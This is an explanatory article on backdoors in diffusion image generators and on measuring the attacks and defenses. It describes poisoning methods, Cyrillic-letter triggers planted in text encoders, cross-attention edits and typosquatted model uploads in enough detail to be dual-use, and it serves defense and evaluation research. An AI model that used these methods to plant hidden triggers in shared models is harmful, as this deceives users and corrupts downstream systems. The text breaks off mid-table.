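# Evaluating backdoor defenses for diffusion image generators, and the attacks built to evade them

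## How backdoors in image generators work

A backdoor is hidden behavior that someone plants in a machine-learning model and that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. Without the trigger, the model behaves normally, so ordinary testing tends to miss the backdoor. Most early work on backdoors concerned classifiers, which sort images into a fixed set of categories. From 2022 on, researchers showed that diffusion models, the image generators behind Stable Diffusion and similar systems, can carry backdoors too. When the trigger is present, the generator produces the target, an output the attacker chose beforehand. Defenses followed quickly, but their effectiveness is hard to measure because an attacker can put a trigger in more places in a generator than in a classifier, and can choose from far more kinds of target.

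### From noise to image

A diffusion model starts from pure random noise and removes a little of it at a time until a picture is left. The network at its center acquires this ability by training on the opposite process. A training program takes a real image $x_0$ and mixes it with Gaussian noise $\epsilon$, in a proportion that depends on the step number $t$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

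Here $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as $t$ grows, so almost nothing of the image remains at the last step. The network receives $x_t$ and $t$, and training adjusts its weights until its output matches the noise added to the image. Generating a new image reverses the process, starting from fresh noise and subtracting part of the network's noise estimate at each step. This is the denoising diffusion probabilistic model (DDPM), and much of the later work builds on it.

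The sampler is the rule that turns the network's estimates into steps. It is separate from the network, so a user can swap one sampler for another without retraining. DDPM's sampler adds a little new randomness at every step and can be very slow. Faster samplers such as DDIM and DPM-Solver can be deterministic, in which case the starting noise alone determines the image.

A text-to-image model needs two more parts. The text encoder converts the prompt into a list of vectors (embeddings); Stable Diffusion takes its encoder ready-made from CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions. The denoising network then reads these embeddings through cross-attention layers. In such a layer each region of the half-finished image supplies a query $Q$, and each word of the prompt supplies a key $K$ and a value $V$, which the layer obtains by multiplying the word's embedding by two learned matrices.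 The output is

$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

where $d_k$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The softmax gives every region a set of weights over the words, and the region receives the correspondingly weighted average of the words' values. If one plots the weights of a single word across the picture, the result is a cross-attention map, which shows how strongly each region responds to that word.

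### Who plants a backdoor, and what a defender has to work with

Most companies cannot afford to train a large generator from scratch, so they download public weights from sites such as Hugging Face and use them as they are or fine-tune them. The literature mostly assumes an attacker who exploits this by altering a clean model and uploading it again under a plausible name. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *EvilEdit*, give the example of an account called "runwaym1", one character away from the genuine "runwayml". Zhai, Pu and colleagues (2023), in *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning*, also consider a victim who pays a cloud platform or contractor to do the training. They assume the attacker controls training but does not know what data the victim will use for testing.

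A backdoor in an image generator can also harm other models trained on its pictures. Wang and colleagues show a model that draws speed limit signs when the prompt asks for a stop sign. A developer who trained a traffic-sign recognizer on such pictures without checking them would build the error into the recognizer. *Unleashing Stealthy Backdoor Pandemic by Infecting a Single Diffusion Model* proposes an attack in which one infected generator spreads backdoors to many downstream models through the synthetic training data it supplies.

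*VillanDiffusion* (Chou, Chen and Ho, 2023) assumes that the defender is a user who has the model's full weights and part of the clean training data. This user checks utility, meaning how well the model works on ordinary inputs, and accepts the model if its images are as good as a clean model's. That assumption is fairly generous, since a customer who uses a generator through a paid interface can only enter prompts and see the resulting images, and cannot inspect cross-attention maps or compute gradients. Someone who downloads a model from a stranger may have the weights but no trustworthy data. A detector that needs both weights and clean images may therefore be useless to many of the people at risk, even if it is very good.

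### A trigger in the starting noise

An attacker can put the trigger in the starting noise or in the prompt. The standard example of a noise trigger is BadDiffusion, which Chou, Chen and Ho built before VillanDiffusion and described in *How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?*. They backdoored a public Google model that generates faces, using a drawing of eyeglasses as the trigger and one particular picture of a cat as the target.

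The attacker sets aside a share of the training images and changes the noising formula for these alone:

$$x'_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,y + (1-\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t})\,r + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

In this formula, $y$ is the cat image and $r$ is a face with the eyeglasses pasted over it. When $t$ is small, the result is nearly identical to the cat image. When $t$ is large, the result is noise centered on the face with eyeglasses, whereas in ordinary training the noise would be centered on zero. The network therefore learns to turn noise that contains the eyeglasses into the cat. The other images go through normal training, so the network still learns to turn plain noise into faces.

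Once the model is in use, anyone who controls the starting noise can trigger the backdoor by adding the eyeglasses to it and running the sampler unchanged. The model then generates the cat, whatever the random noise. Without the eyeglasses, it generates faces as before.

On 32 × 32 pixel images, Chou and colleagues found that poisoning 5% of the training data was enough to plant a backdoor for most pairs of trigger and target, and that fine-tuning for as few as 10 passes through the data sometimes sufficed. The face model needed 20%. Even when they poisoned half of the data, the faces it generated without the trigger scored about 10% better than the original model's on the Fréchet Inception Distance, a common measure of how closely generated images resemble real ones. Some of that gain probably comes from the extra training, but a user who checks only image quality would have no reason to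 reject the model. The trigger does not have to be a meaningful object. *A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models* (2025) gives a small white box as its example.

This channel is limited in practice because generation software normally draws the starting noise itself, so a person typing prompts doesn't supply it. An attacker therefore needs some control over the code that runs the model, or an application that accepts images. BadDiffusion also worked in inpainting, where the model repairs a damaged image supplied by the user, and the trigger can be placed in that image.

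TrojDiff and VillanDiffusion are related attacks that recur throughout the literature. TrojDiff plants noise triggers in DDPM and DDIM models but assumes that the attacker controls both the training and the sampler. VillanDiffusion does not require control of the sampler, and it extends the attack to many more models and samplers and to triggers in captions.

Whether a backdoor works can depend on the sampler. BadDiffusion fails with deterministic samplers such as DDIM and DPM-Solver, and Chou and colleagues traced the failure to a factor of one half in the equation those samplers solve. To steer triggered noise toward the target, the network must add a correction at each step, and this correction must be twice as large under a deterministic sampler as under a fully random one. VillanDiffusion derives the right size for either case. Results from testing an attack or a defense with one sampler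 therefore may not hold for another.

### A trigger in the prompt

For text, the usual example is the attack in *Rickrolling the Artist* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting, 2022). It alters only the text encoder of Stable Diffusion, leaving the denoising network, the sampler and the image decoder unchanged.

The attacker starts with two copies of the clean encoder, a teacher whose weights stay frozen and a student whose weights change. The attacker then takes ordinary captions and replaces every Latin o with a Cyrillic o, which looks identical on screen but has a different character code, so the encoder receives different input. Training pushes the student's embedding of each altered caption toward the teacher's embedding of a fixed target prompt describing Rick Astley. A second loss term keeps the student's embeddings of unaltered captions close to the teacher's, so the student remains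 useful for ordinary prompts. Planting one backdoor took about 100 seconds on a single GPU.

The attacker then publishes the student as if it were the original encoder. If a user installs it and asks for a boat on a lake, the denoising network draws one. But if one o in the prompt is Cyrillic, the encoder encodes the prompt as a description of Rick Astley, and the network draws him instead. A single character was usually enough, though for some prompts Struppek and colleagues had to replace several to remove every trace of the original request. They fitted as many as 32 backdoors into one encoder, each with its own trigger character.

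Struppek and colleagues suggest that a Cyrillic letter could get into someone's prompt through a malicious version of a tool that offers to improve prompts, or through poisoned prompts that circulate online for others to copy. A trigger can also be an ordinary phrase, such as "beautiful cat", which Wang and colleagues use. A user who knows nothing of the attack will eventually type such a phrase on their own and set off the backdoor.

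Other text-triggered attacks do not change the text encoder. BadT2I (Zhai and colleagues) fine-tunes the denoising network so that a trigger in the prompt changes a patch, an object or the style of the picture. EvilEdit needs no training or data. It computes new cross-attention matrices that map the trigger's embedding to what the old matrices produced for the target's, while changing as little else as possible. The calculation takes under a second on a consumer graphics card and alters 2.2% of the model's parameters. *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) also describes planting a backdoor through a light edit to cross-attention, with the prompt's meaning as the trigger. A defense that checks only the text encoder would miss all of these attacks.

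### What the attacker can make the model produce

A backdoored classifier can go wrong only by giving the wrong label from a fixed list, so an evaluator can count how often triggered inputs receive the label the attacker wanted. A generator outputs a whole picture, and an attacker may want to control all of it or a small part. BackdoorDM, a 2025 benchmark for attacks and defenses on diffusion models, sorts attackers' possible targets into five types.

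When the target is a fixed image, every triggered input produces that same image, such as the cat in BadDiffusion, regardless of the original request. With an image patch as the target, the model still follows the prompt but adds a preset block of pixels to the picture. For example, a triggered prompt for a dog would produce a dog with the attacker's small square in the image.

The other types of target change the requested picture by adding an object, replacing an object or adding a style. An added object appears within the requested scene, such as a swan beside the boat on a lake. In BadT2I's example of a replaced object, the prompt describes a dog sitting in an upturned umbrella, and the triggered model draws a cat in the umbrella. Zhai and colleagues took pictures of cats, changed "cat" to "dog" in the captions and added the trigger. They then trained the network to denoise each picture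 as a clean copy of the network would under the true caption. They needed at most 500 pictures of the two animals. An added style keeps the content but changes the look. For example, one of the Rickrolling backdoors turns the requested scene into a black-and-white photograph.

If the attacker's target is a fixed image, a program can check the backdoor's output by comparing its pixels with the target. This doesn't work for a target such as a cat in an umbrella, which can look different every time and still be what the attacker wanted. Struppek and colleagues encountered this problem early on and remarked that a success rate does not easily capture such behavior.

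### Detecting an input, detecting a model, removing a backdoor

The word "defense" covers several different jobs, and a method that does one of them well may be no help with the others.

Input-level detection checks whether a given prompt or noise sample carries a trigger. It suits the operator of a running service, who can refuse a suspicious request and keep using the model. A simple detector that scans prompts for non-Latin characters would catch the Cyrillic o, but Struppek and colleagues expect it to fail against emojis and acronyms. It would presumably also flag every innocent prompt in Russian.

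Model-level detection means deciding whether a model contains a backdoor, normally before anyone deploys it and without any triggered inputs. One approach, trigger inversion, uses optimization to reconstruct an unknown trigger from the model's behavior. Chou and colleagues tried another approach, borrowed from work on classifiers, in which they disturbed the weights of a BadDiffusion model to see whether its output would collapse into the hidden target. It sometimes did, but the result depended heavily on the settings, and the error in the recovered target rose sharply when they raised the learning rate from 0.0001 to 0.0002. A defender who does not know the target has no obvious way to tell which setting is right.

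Removal means disabling the backdoor while keeping the model useful. In principle it requires no detection, since users could clean every model they download. Fine-tuning is the obvious method, but Wang and colleagues report that EvilEdit still succeeded in up to 90% of cases after 1,500 steps of fine-tuning on all parameters. Another option, which takes less compute, is to leave the weights alone and block the backdoor during generation. Chou and colleagues reported finding by accident that clipping pixel values to the range from −1 to 1 at every denoising step disabled BadDiffusion, with little loss in the quality of ordinary images. They warned that clipping might not withstand an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defense. Even without such an attack, clipping was less effective when they tested it again on VillanDiffusion's wider range of models and samplers.

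## Measuring a backdoor that produces a fixed image or patch

Even when the target is a fixed image that evaluators can recognize by comparing pixels, they need separate metrics for how reliably the trigger produces the target and how well the model works without the trigger.

### MSE, FID and LPIPS

To find out whether the trigger works, most papers use the mean squared error (MSE). If the generated image $\hat y$ and the target $y$ each consist of $n$ pixel values, then

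$$\mathrm{MSE}(\hat y, y)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(\hat y_j-y_j)^2$$

A perfect copy has an MSE of zero. Chou and colleagues added the trigger to 10,000 random noise samples, generated an image from each and reported the average MSE. In *BackdoorDM*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2025) also averaged over 10,000 images.

An MSE means little unless it is compared with that of a model with no backdoor. Such a model never produces the target, but its MSE depends on which image the target is. For clean CIFAR-10 models, Chou and colleagues measured 0.106 for a target they call "Corner", 0.241 for a hat and 0.338 for a shoe. For the clean face model with the cat as the target, they measured 0.385. An MSE of 0.1 therefore means that the backdoor fails completely if the target is "Corner", but works at least partly if the target is the shoe.

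Some papers add the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares local brightness, contrast and pattern and equals 1 for identical images. Chou and colleagues found that it followed the same trend as MSE, but it is still useful for checking MSE values. In their test of clipping on a model with the hat target and 10% poisoned data, the printed MSE of 0.00108 with clipping is probably a misprint for 0.108. It is lower than the 0.00701 without clipping, which would mean that clipping helped the attacker. But clipping reduced SSIM from 0.967 to 0.283, and the clipped models with 5% and 20% poisoned data had MSEs of 0.124 and 0.109.

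For ordinary images the usual metric is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). The evaluator feeds real and generated images through Inception, a network trained to classify photographs, and takes a vector of features for each image. The real images' vectors have mean $\mu_r$ and covariance $\Sigma_r$, and the generated ones $\mu_g$ and $\Sigma_g$. The distance is

$$\mathrm{FID}=\lVert\mu_r-\mu_g\rVert^2+\mathrm{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

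Chou and colleagues computed the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), where lower is better, between 10,000 images generated without the trigger and the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. Because FID compares whole collections, it cannot show whether a model generated the right image for a given prompt. It would also barely change if the target appeared in only a few of the images generated without the trigger.

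Chou and colleagues fine-tuned a clean model on clean data for 50 epochs to see how much of BadDiffusion's improvement in FID came from extra training alone. They report an FID of about 28.59 for this model and call it better than the original model's 14.83. Lower FID is better, so either the figure or the comment must be wrong, and the comparison can't show how much the extra training contributed.

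LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) measures how far apart two individual images are in the features of an image-recognition network. For text-to-image models, Lin and colleagues used it to compare the images that the clean and backdoored models produced from the same ordinary prompt and starting noise. A value of zero means that the attack left the output unchanged. LPIPS does not distinguish a loss of quality from a harmless change. It also requires the clean original model, which researchers have but people who download a suspicious model usually do not.

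Two attacks can have similar FID scores but very different LPIPS scores. In BackdoorDM's tests of object replacement, BadT2I had an FID of 17.95 and an LPIPS of 0.2133. An attack based on textual inversion, which learns an embedding for a new word, had a slightly worse FID of 18.44 but an LPIPS of only 0.0055. Image quality was similar under both attacks, but BadT2I changed the images generated from ordinary prompts far more.

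### Fixed images on CIFAR-10

Lin and colleagues ran four noise-triggered attacks on a DDPM for CIFAR-10, with a cartoon cat as the target image. The poisoning ratio, the share of training images that were poisoned, was 10%. Lower values are better for the attacker in every column.

| Attack | MSE to target | FID | Run time of the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion | 0.0200 | 18.21 | 1.1 hours |
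| TrojDiff | 0.0700 | 19.71 | 23.1 hours |
| InviBackdoor | 0.0950 | 58.19 | 9.1 hours |
| VillanDiffusion | 0.0300 | 13.50 | 1.1 hours |

A version of VillanDiffusion triggered by the words "latte coffee" in a caption reached an MSE of 0.0010 and an FID of 28.81. That test used a different model and dataset and poisoned all of the training data, so a direct comparison would be unfair.

InviBackdoor's last place is surprising because the attack optimizes the error on which it did worst. Li, Ma and Cheng designed it in *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Diffusion Models* (2024) to replace conspicuous triggers, such as eyeglasses, with one too faint to notice. The attacker alternates between training the trigger and training the model. To train the trigger, the attacker freezes the model, generates images from triggered noise, and adjusts the trigger to reduce the images' MSE to the target, keeping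 every value of the trigger within a small bound. The attacker then freezes the trigger and trains the model on clean and poisoned images. Adjusting the trigger requires computing gradients through the whole sampling process, so Li and colleagues use the faster DDIM sampler.

The FID column is hard to interpret alone because the table has no row for an unattacked model, and figures from other papers are a poor substitute. Chou and colleagues and Lin and colleagues both attacked a CIFAR-10 model with BadDiffusion, using a grey box as the trigger, 10% poisoning and 50 passes through the data. Chou and colleagues got FIDs between 8.41 and 10.98, depending on the target, while Lin and colleagues got 18.21. Lin and colleagues used a different target and may have used different software. Whatever the cause, the gap is larger than most of the differences between attacks in the table.

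### Why the mean needs a success rate beside it

Lin and colleagues concluded that the fixed-image attacks generally perform similarly well. The averages alone cannot support this, because very different sets of images can have the same average.

Suppose a complete failure has an MSE to the cat of about 0.36, close to what Chou and colleagues measured for a clean face model. A mean of 0.02 could then come from a backdoor that works perfectly about 94% of the time and fails completely otherwise, since $0.02/0.36\approx0.056$. It could also come from a backdoor that produces a slightly wrong cat every time. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an MSE of 0.02 in every image corresponds to a typical error of about 14% of the brightness range, and the cat would still be easy to recognize. The table doesn't show which of these happened with BadDiffusion.

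The ambiguity matters more when evaluating a defense. Under the same assumption, a defense that raised the mean to 0.18 might have blurred every cat beyond recognition, or it might have stopped half of the attacks and had no effect on the other half. If the target were an illegal image, the second outcome would be inadequate because half of the attacks would still produce it.

The remedy is to count successes. With $N$ triggered images and a threshold $\tau$, the attack success rate is

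$$\mathrm{ASR}_\tau=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\!\left[\mathrm{MSE}(\hat y_i,y)<\tau\right]$$

The mean error gives only an upper bound on the share of images that fail. By Markov's inequality, the share with an error of at least $\tau$ cannot exceed the mean divided by $\tau$. With a mean of 0.02, up to 20% of images could fail at a threshold of 0.1, and all of them could fail at a threshold of 0.01. The evaluator also has to publish the threshold and check that a clean model's success rate is zero. For the "Corner" target, a threshold of 0.2 would probably count most of a clean model's images as successes, because their average error is only 0.106.

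*TooBad* (Truong and Le, 2026) reports success rate alongside MSE and SSIM, and its results show that success rate and MSE can rank attacks differently. On face images with 10% poisoning, VillanDiffusion succeeded in 76% of cases with an MSE of 0.051. UIBDiffusion, an attack with a nearly invisible trigger, succeeded in 71% of cases but had a lower MSE of 0.046.

Truong and Le also found a case in which the mean was wrong. With little poisoned data, the models attacked with VillanDiffusion and UIBDiffusion responded to the trigger with black images full of artifacts. These images didn't show the target at all, but they had "abnormally low MSE" and a high SSIM. A black picture can be numerically close to any target that is mostly dark, so someone looking only at the MSE would have concluded that the attacks worked. Truong and Le marked the values as invalid and reported success rates at or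 near zero.

### Patches

A patch target also has known pixels, so MSE still applies, but only to the region where the patch belongs, because the rest of the picture depends on the prompt and has no single correct version. BackdoorDM's version of BadT2I places a 128 × 128 pixel patch in the top left corner of a 512 × 512 picture, which is one sixteenth of the area. Averaging over the whole picture would shrink an error of 0.3 inside the patch to about 0.02, making a missing patch look almost correct.

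Lin and colleagues compared BadT2I with BiBadDiff, which poisons only the training data and does not change the training procedure. Both attacks targeted Stable Diffusion 1.5.

| Attack | MSE to patch | FID | LPIPS | Poisoned images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadT2I | 0.0087 | 21.34 | 0.3099 | 500 |
| BiBadDiff | 0.2353 | 105.20 | 0.5375 | 850 |

BadT2I did better on every measure. A judge model detected its patch in 99.6% of triggered pictures, against 34.1% for BiBadDiff. BiBadDiff also badly damaged the model's ordinary output, with an FID of 105. Lin and colleagues suspect that their prompts caused BiBadDiff's poor results. The original work on BiBadDiff used short captions of the form "A photo of a [class name]" and a small classification dataset, while BackdoorDM uses longer descriptions of everyday scenes. The result is good evidence that BiBadDiff does not work well with realistic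 prompts, but it doesn't contradict the original finding.

### A change of sampler can look like a defense

The choice of sampler, which has nothing to do with security, had the largest effect in BackdoorDM's fixed-image experiments. When Lin and colleagues replaced DDPM's sampler with DDIM, BadDiffusion's MSE rose from 0.02 to 0.36, so the backdoor had essentially stopped working. The FID improved from 18.21 to 14.46.

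Chou and colleagues had already reported that BadDiffusion was less effective with the DDIM sampler than with DDPM. With a stop sign as both trigger and target and 10% poisoning, the attack had little effect under DDIM. Its MSE was 0.128, close to the clean model's 0.148, compared with 0.0095 under DDPM. The cause is the factor of one half that they later identified in VillanDiffusion.

Changing the sampler affected other attacks differently. TrojDiff's MSE stayed at 0.07 under DDIM, while VillanDiffusion's rose from 0.03 to 0.14 with each of three faster samplers, DPM-Solver, UniPC and Heun. VillanDiffusion was built to handle many samplers, but the settings that Lin and colleagues list for it use the correction meant for random samplers, which may explain the rise. An attacker who expected users to prefer fast samplers would presumably have trained with the correction for deterministic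 samplers.

Every test of a defense therefore needs a trivial baseline, which reports the effect of a simple change the user could make instead. Elijah, a method that reconstructs the trigger and retrains the model against it, raised BadDiffusion's MSE by 0.34 in BackdoorDM's tests. Switching to the DDIM sampler raised it by the same amount without any retraining. Elijah may still be worth using, because its effect holds for people who keep the DDPM sampler, but this result alone does not show that reconstructing the trigger achieved more than changing the sampler would. Clipping and a short round of fine-tuning on clean images would also be sensible baselines.

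The sampler must also stay the same before and after the defense. If an evaluator measured the attack with DDPM and then tested the defended model with DDIM to save time, even a defense that did nothing would appear to remove BadDiffusion completely.

### The effect of the poisoning ratio

Lin and colleagues repeated three of the CIFAR-10 attacks with more poisoned data. Each cell gives the MSE followed by the FID.

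| Poisoning ratio | BadDiffusion | TrojDiff | VillanDiffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.02 / 18.21 | 0.07 / 19.71 | 0.03 / 13.50 |
| 30% | 0.000026 / 18.46 | 0.07 / 19.81 | 0.000016 / 13.18 |
| 50% | 0.0000045 / 19.27 | 0.07 / 19.68 | 0.0000029 / 14.43 |
| 70% | 0.0000031 / 20.95 | 0.07 / 19.82 | 0.0000021 / 15.80 |
| 90% | 0.0000025 / 26.54 | 0.07 / 19.28 | 0.0000020 / 21.36 |

Between 10% and 30%, BadDiffusion's error fell by a factor of about 760 while its FID hardly changed. At 30%, the mean error is small enough to put a tight limit on the failure rate. If a complete failure has an error of 0.36, fewer than one image in 10,000 can have failed. On a scale from 0 to 1, the typical error is already about one of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file, so further reductions have no practical meaning.

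The main comparison, at 10% poisoning, thus falls on the steepest part of the curve, where small differences in training can change the ranking. BadDiffusion had a lower error than VillanDiffusion at 10% and a higher one from 30% on. Chou and colleagues found that the error for the hat target fell similarly, from 0.158 at 5% poisoning to 0.007 at 10% and 0.00001 at 20%. They considered 5% sufficient for most pairs of trigger and target, but with the grey box trigger and the hat target, the error at 5% was still about two thirds of a clean model's.

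TrojDiff's error did not change with the poisoning ratio. Lin and colleagues suggest this is because TrojDiff adds poisoned images to the dataset instead of altering existing ones. That could explain its stable FID, but not why its MSE stays at 0.07 when almost all of the data is poisoned. Because the error is the same at every ratio and under both samplers, it looks more like a constant flaw in every image than like occasional failures, but a success rate would have distinguished the two.

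More poisoned data does not guarantee a working backdoor. In Lin and colleagues' BackdoorDM tests on face images, with 50% poisoning, the eyeglasses trigger and a cat target, BadDiffusion's MSE fell only to 0.26 and VillanDiffusion's to 0.35. Chou and colleagues had reported 0.00002 for BadDiffusion with the same ratio and trigger. They trained for 100 passes in batches of 64 images, while Lin and colleagues trained for 50 passes in batches of 4. Lin and colleagues say more training may be necessary. A defense tested on these models would appear to succeed because the backdoors had barely formed.

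At the other end of the scale, TooBad works with far less poisoned data than earlier attacks. Truong and Le first optimize a faint trigger on the clean model, so that noise containing it already drifts toward the target, and only then plant the backdoor with VillanDiffusion's method. Finding the trigger took about 5 minutes, compared with roughly 2 hours for the rest. In their tests on CIFAR-10 with a hat as the target, the success rates were:

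| Poisoning ratio | VillanDiffusion | UIBDiffusion | TooBad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0% | 0% | 68% |
| 1% | 0% | 0% | 93% |
| 5% | 38% | 16% | 98% |
| 10% | 96% | 74% | 99% |

The attack's developers reported these results themselves, and nobody else appears to have repeated them yet. If they hold, a poisoning ratio of 1% can produce no backdoor or one that works almost every time, depending on how the attacker chose the trigger. Researchers who test a defense across poisoning ratios should therefore report the attack's pre-defense success rate at each ratio, so readers can see whether there was a working backdoor to remove.

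## Measuring a backdoor that changes an object, a concept or a style

When a backdoor replaces dogs with cats, a human or automatic judge has to decide what each picture shows. Any picture of a cat counts as a success, so there is no single image to compare pixels with. Comparing against the clean model's picture of a dog, made from the same prompt and starting noise, doesn't work either, because a triggered picture can differ from it whether the backdoor worked or the attack damaged the model. In BackdoorDM's tests, switching from one automatic judge to another changed an attack's success rate from 37% to 61%.

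### Scores for triggered and ordinary prompts

The simplest automatic judge is an image classifier with frozen weights. BackdoorDM uses a vision transformer (ViT), a network that cuts a picture into small squares, relates them to one another through attention and outputs a label from a fixed list. If $C(\hat y_i)$ is the label for the $i$-th triggered picture and $c^*$ is the target class, the attack success rate over $N$ pictures is

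$$\mathrm{ASR}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\!\left[C(\hat y_i)=c^*\right]$$

Such classifiers are usually trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. A few of these are kinds of cat, so the evaluator must decide which labels count as "cat". Another category is "seashore", and a picture of small cats on a wide beach may well get that label. The formula would then count a successful attack as a failure.

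The alternative is a multimodal model, which can take a picture and a question about it and output an answer. Lin and colleagues use OpenAI's GPT-4o and count a triggered picture as a success if the output is yes to a question such as "Is there a cat in this picture?" The cat doesn't have to dominate the scene, and the evaluator can ask about targets that no classifier has a category for.

Both versions of ASR ignore the rest of the prompt. The preservation success rate (PSR) covers that part. For each triggered prompt, the judge answers a set of yes/no questions $Q_i$ about everything the user asked for except the object that the attacker replaced. With $J=1$ for a yes and $J=0$ for a no,

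$$\mathrm{PSR}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{|Q_i|}\sum_{q\in Q_i}J(\hat y_i,q)$$

Accuracy (ACC) is the share of yes answers calculated in the same way for prompts without the trigger, but with no object left out. Like FID and LPIPS, it measures utility, but it does so by checking whether each picture matches its own prompt.

CLIP offers a cheaper check that needs no questions. It converts a picture into a vector $u$ and a text into a vector $v$, and the evaluator computes the cosine of the angle between them:

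$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

For the target CLIP score, $u$ comes from a triggered picture and $v$ from a description of what the attacker wanted, so a high score means the backdoor works. For the benign CLIP score, $u$ comes from an ordinary picture and $v$ from that picture's prompt, so a high score means the model is still useful.

The target score is hard to interpret alone. "Three black cats on a beach" and "three black dogs on a beach" differ by one word, so a picture of the dogs still scores fairly high against the description of the cats. A better test checks whether the picture scores higher against the target description than against the original prompt. The evaluator also needs a clean copy of CLIP, because the Rickrolling attack alters the CLIP encoder inside Stable Diffusion. With the altered copy, a score meant to compare a picture with the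 user's triggered prompt would compare it with the attacker's target instead.

### One prompt through the judge

For example, a backdoor might replace dogs with cats, and the prompt might be "three black dogs on a beach". The judge first extracts the objects, dogs and a beach, from the prompt. For an ordinary picture, it then answers whether each object is present. If the model drew three black dogs on grass, one of the two answers is yes, so the picture contributes 50% to ACC.

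When the trigger is in the prompt, the evaluator measures ASR by asking whether the picture contains a cat. The questions for PSR cover only the beach, because a working backdoor is supposed to remove the dogs. An evaluator who also cares about number and color has to add questions about them that don't mention dogs. "Are there three black dogs?" would get a no for a picture of three black cats, even though the backdoor preserved the number and color. "Are there three animals?" and "Are the animals black?" avoid the problem.

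The scores for four possible pictures would be as follows.

| Triggered picture | Cat? | PSR, objects only | PSR with number and color |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three black cats on a beach | yes | 100% | 100% |
| One white cat on a beach | yes | 100% | 33% |
| One ginger cat on a sofa | yes | 0% | 0% |
| Three black dogs on a beach | no | 100% | 100% |

For these four pictures, ASR is 75%, while PSR is 75% with the short list of questions and 58% with the longer one, using the same judge. Two papers can therefore report different PSRs for the same attack merely because they split prompts into questions differently.

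In the last row, the trigger had no effect, so the picture still contains everything the user asked for and PSR is perfect. This matters when reading published results, because an attack that never works would get about the best PSR the generator can reach.

Asking only whether the picture shows a cat also leaves some cases unclear. If it shows two cats and a dog, the target is present but the replacement is incomplete. A weak backdoor might also produce an animal with a dog's body and a cat's face. A stricter ASR would require a yes for the cat and a no for the dog. Asking about the dog also helps test defenses, because a defense that merely ruins every triggered picture brings the share of cats to zero, while one that restores normal behavior brings the dogs back.

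### Object replacement in BackdoorDM

Lin and colleagues tested five object-replacement attacks on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Two of them, textual inversion and DreamBooth, use personalization, a technique meant to teach a generator a new subject from a handful of pictures. DreamBooth does this by fine-tuning the network itself. The scores from GPT-4o, in percent, were:

| Attack | ASR | PSR | ACC |
|---|---|---|---|
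| Rickrolling | 96.80 | 5.50 | 83.41 |
| Textual inversion | 88.70 | 30.34 | 84.27 |
| EvilEdit | 61.10 | 85.25 | 83.01 |
| DreamBooth | 51.30 | 60.22 | 70.87 |
| BadT2I | 40.30 | 82.19 | 83.94 |

The rankings of the attacks by ASR and by PSR are exact opposites if EvilEdit is excluded. Rickrolling is first by ASR and last by PSR, while BadT2I is last by ASR and second by PSR, behind EvilEdit.

Rickrolling has a low PSR because it replaces the user's whole prompt with the attacker's. It produces the attacker's target almost every time, but a user who asked for a detailed scene and got an unrelated picture would immediately know something was wrong. EvilEdit and BadT2I leave most of the scene in place, so a user could mistake the wrong animal for an ordinary generator error. An attacker would therefore prefer Rickrolling for spreading a forbidden image and EvilEdit for corrupting a training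 set unnoticed.

Part of a high PSR can come from failed attacks. Let $s$ be the average preservation in pictures where the backdoor succeeded and $f$ the average where it failed. Then

$$\mathrm{PSR}=\mathrm{ASR}\cdot s+(1-\mathrm{ASR})\cdot f$$

The tables do not give $s$, but results for another model allow a rough estimate. A copy of Lin and colleagues' model card on the third-party site AlphaNeural also lists results for Stable Diffusion 2.0, where BadT2I's object backdoor succeeded in only 8.3% of cases and had a PSR of 91.96%, so $f$ is probably about 92%. With that value, preservation in the successful pictures on Stable Diffusion 1.5 would be about 81% for EvilEdit and 68% for BadT2I, which widens EvilEdit's lead from 3 points to 13. An evaluator who has the individual answers can compute $s$ directly and should publish it.

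ACC is similar for all the attacks except DreamBooth. Textual inversion's LPIPS showed that it barely altered ordinary pictures, so its ACC of 84.27% must be close to what the unattacked model would get. The missing 16% would then come from requests that Stable Diffusion 1.5 fails to draw even without an attack and from mistakes by the judge. Rickrolling, EvilEdit and BadT2I lowered ACC from that level by about a point or less. DreamBooth lowered it by 13 points, probably because fine-tuning on a few pictures of one subject also affects how the network draws other things.

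The ranking by ASR also depends on the judge. EvilEdit's success rate was 61.1% according to GPT-4o but 37.1% according to ViT. If both judges scored the same pictures, their verdicts differed on at least 24% of them. The GPT-4o rates are all multiples of 0.1%, which is consistent with 1,000 pictures per attack, and chance cannot explain such a large gap in a sample of that size. One likely reason is that ViT gives each picture a single label, so it can miss a cat in a busy scene by labeling something else. GPT-4o may also count too many pictures as successes. A person could check these explanations by looking at a hundred of the pictures on which the verdicts differ.

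Success rates measured by ViT and by GPT-4o cannot yet be compared directly. Comparing EvilEdit's 37.1% from ViT with BadT2I's 40.3% from GPT-4o would suggest that BadT2I works better, but EvilEdit scores 21 points higher when GPT-4o is used for both. The same mistake could make a useless defense look good if its developers used GPT-4o to measure the attack before the defense and ViT to measure it afterward.

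### Styles, and styles that change the content

Lin and colleagues used black and white as the target style. The table gives GPT-4o's scores in percent for both versions of Stable Diffusion.

| Attack | Model | ASR | PSR | ACC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling | 1.5 | 96.30 | 65.92 | 86.18 |
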